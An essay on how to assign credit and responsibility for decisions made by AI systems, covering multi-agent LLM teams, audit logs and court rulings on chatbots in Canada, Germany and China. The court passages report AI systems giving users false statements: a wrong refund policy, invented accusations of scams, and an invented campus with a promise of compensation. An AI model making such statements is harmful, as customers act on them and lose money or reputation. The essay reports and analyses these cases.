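If we assign credit by removing agents from a team with an orchestrator, the orchestrator gets much of the credit, because the team may not work at all without it. If we instead keep each agent's role but run it on a different language model, the credit is spread more evenly. Lu and colleagues measured how evenly it is spread on a scale from 0, where one agent gets all the credit, to 1, where every agent gets the same. For teams led by an orchestrator in a planning game, the figure was 0.58 when they removed agents and 0.93 when they replaced the models.

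Some engineers save money by asking a language model to predict how a team would do without one of its agents. In the same game, these predictions were wrong in 30 to 52 per cent of cases, mostly because the model predicted success where the smaller team failed. A more capable model did not reliably do better.

The weighting usually matters less. Leave-one-out often ranked the agents in much the same order as the Shapley value. In a test with office tasks, however, two agents had the same role, and the second added nothing. Leave-one-out gave most agents in this team almost no credit, because the full team could manage without any one of them. The Shapley value gave them more, because it also counts what an agent would add to a smaller team.

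The choice of which result to measure made the most striking difference. Lu and colleagues studied a team of models that gives medical advice, replacing the model behind each agent in turn. They scored the team once on correct diagnoses and once on medical ethics questions, and the two rankings of the agents were almost opposite. Replacing the model behind the "specialist" made diagnoses slightly less accurate but improved the ethics score more than any other replacement did.

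These findings do not make credit arbitrary. Once an engineer has said what she might change and what result she wants, she can find out by experiment which agent to work on. But whether the specialist settled on a diagnosis last Tuesday doesn't depend on whether she later scores the team for accuracy or for ethics, so she can't use the score to identify what made the decision.

### Decisions spread over many steps

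*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) argues that when models delegate work to other models, the decision does not happen at any single point. In the shop, an orchestrator might pass a complaint to one model that summarises it and another that looks up the refund policy. The second model might then query a supplier's program to check whether the guarantee covers lamps. The orchestrator combines the results and replies to the customer. Solozobov describes such a decision as a network of smaller decisions, each with its own information and reasoning.

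It may be hard to say who is responsible when one AI model, the orchestrator, assigns tasks to others. The orchestrator is nominally in charge but sees little of how the other models reached their answers, while each of those models controls its own task but sees little of the rest. This is a version of what philosophers call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a bad result that nobody can say who is to blame. Krook (2026) adds in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that even a single model follows both the developer's standing instructions and the user's request.

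Solozobov argues that ordinary logs don't solve the problem because they record that a payment went out but not why the program had permission to send it. He proposes that each model record the task it received, the limits it checked and the work it passed on. He warns that a model may give a reason that had no effect on what it did, and that an outside supplier may refuse to share its records. He bases the proposal on an analysis of how such systems work and has not yet tested it.

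Solozobov is right about the records, but missing records only prevent us from finding out what made the decision. A committee that loses its minutes has still made its decisions. A decision can also have an owner even if it took many steps. The woman who refused the job used a train timetable, a calculator and her sister's advice, but the refusal was hers because she could have weighed them differently. If the orchestrator can question or overrule the supplier's answer, it is a good candidate for what made the decision. If every program just passes on its result and a fixed rule combines the results, perhaps nothing in the system decided, as in the voting puzzle with the three checkers.

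People can be answerable for what an AI system does even if they neither controlled it nor foresaw its behavior in detail, though some writers conclude that nobody is responsible in such cases. Krook traces the term "responsibility gap" to Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that manufacturers lack control over machines that learn, because they cannot foresee what the machines will do. But someone who keeps a tiger has to answer for its bites, even though he did not choose them. Several people can also be fully answerable for the same harm, so involving many people need not leave each with only a small part of the blame.

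### Moffatt v. Air Canada

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows how a tribunal can settle who is responsible for a decision without settling what made it. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to look for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket. But the reply also linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept applications after travel.

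Moffatt bought flights there and back for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied within a week. The airline refused, though one of its representatives admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words".

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that it made no difference whether information came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. He ordered Air Canada to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for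 a total of $812.02.

Rivers could decide the case without a theory of what chatbots are, so the case doesn't support either the view that chatbots make decisions or the view that they don't. The airline would have been liable for the same mistake on an ordinary web page, which decides nothing. Its argument would also have been weak if the chatbot had made a decision, because employees make decisions and companies often have to answer for what their employees tell customers.

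### Later rulings and laws

Two German courts reached similar conclusions in May 2026. One, in Hamm, ruled on a case in which a chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, a beauty company, had falsely told customers that the company's two directors, both doctors, were specialists in plastic surgery. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party. According to the law firm Härting, the court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) notes that the ruling was not yet final in June and that the company could appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

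*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) discusses the second case, in which Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, wrongly stated that a publisher ran subscription scams. Google replied that the summaries only convey what other people have written. The Munich court disagreed, and the headnote of its decision (LG München I, 2026) describes the summaries as Google's own content. PPC Land lists three reasons: the summaries are worded differently from the sources, they contain claims found in none of them, and the victims would otherwise have no legal remedy. The court granted a preliminary injunction, and Google told Xpert.Digital (2026) that it intended to appeal.

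The last of these reasons is about what should happen to victims, and it would hold even if nobody had written or chosen the false sentence. The Prindle Institute (2026), an ethics centre, says that people, unlike AI, can make intentional choices about what they say. If that is right, neither Google nor its program chose this sentence. The court could still attribute it to the company that published it. Schneier and Sanders (2026) report in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* that the court called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

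A Chinese case had a different result. In June 2025 a man named Liang asked an AI system about a university, and it invented a campus. When he showed that the campus did not exist, the system promised to compensate him if it was wrong and suggested that he sue, which he did. Sixth Tone reports that the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected his claim because the AI "cannot independently make legally binding expressions of intent" and the developer had not authorised it to make them on its behalf. Gowling WLG says that neither side appealed against the January 2026 decision and that Chinese courts now ask whether the provider was at fault.

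The tribunal in Canada and the court in China both refused to treat software as a legal person, but only the Canadian tribunal made the company pay. The fact that a program cannot be held responsible for a statement doesn't mean that its owner must be. Air Canada's chatbot gave false information about the airline's own refunds to a customer who was about to buy a ticket, whereas the developer in Liang's case had no connection to the university.

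When legal liability depends on a state of mind, courts may look for it in the people behind the software. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* points out that liability for defamation usually depends on whether the speaker knew that a statement was false, or was reckless or careless about whether it was. The article says that algorithms cannot form the necessary intent, and suggests that courts may therefore ask whether the company was reckless in designing or using the program.

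A 2025 California law, AB 316, applies to people who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. According to DLA Piper, they may not argue in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", but they may still present evidence about causation, about what they could have foreseen and about other people's share of the fault. The law excludes this defense without denying that an AI can act autonomously.

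### "The algorithm decided"

A bank that turns down a loan may tell the applicant that "the algorithm decided". Strictly speaking, an algorithm is a method, like long division, and a method does nothing by itself. If the bank means "algorithm" in this sense, it is making a category mistake much like the one Locke saw in talk of faculties that act. His correction, which turns "her will chose" into "she chose", does not work here because the method is not a power of the applicant or the bank. We still have to find out who or what followed it.

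More often, people use "the algorithm" to mean a running program. A running program does things, so it isn't a category mistake to say that it decides, and whether it does depends on what it does. A program that rejects every applicant with a score below 600 is no more a decider than a sieve is, but one that reconsiders when an applicant sends a letter from her new employer is more plausibly a decider.

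The phrase "the algorithm decided" does the most harm when the bank uses it to deny responsibility. Even if the program did decide, that wouldn't excuse the bank, just as a manager who lets a junior colleague approve loans still has to answer for the results. Nobody would accept "my will chose, so don't blame me", because the will belongs to the speaker. The bank's excuse is more tempting because the program really is separate from the bank.

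Still, the applicant may learn something useful from the phrase, namely that no person read her application. The bank could say this more clearly: "We refuse anyone who scores below 600, and our program gave you 580." She would then know to ask who chose 600, whether the program used the correct salary, and who at the bank can change the answer.
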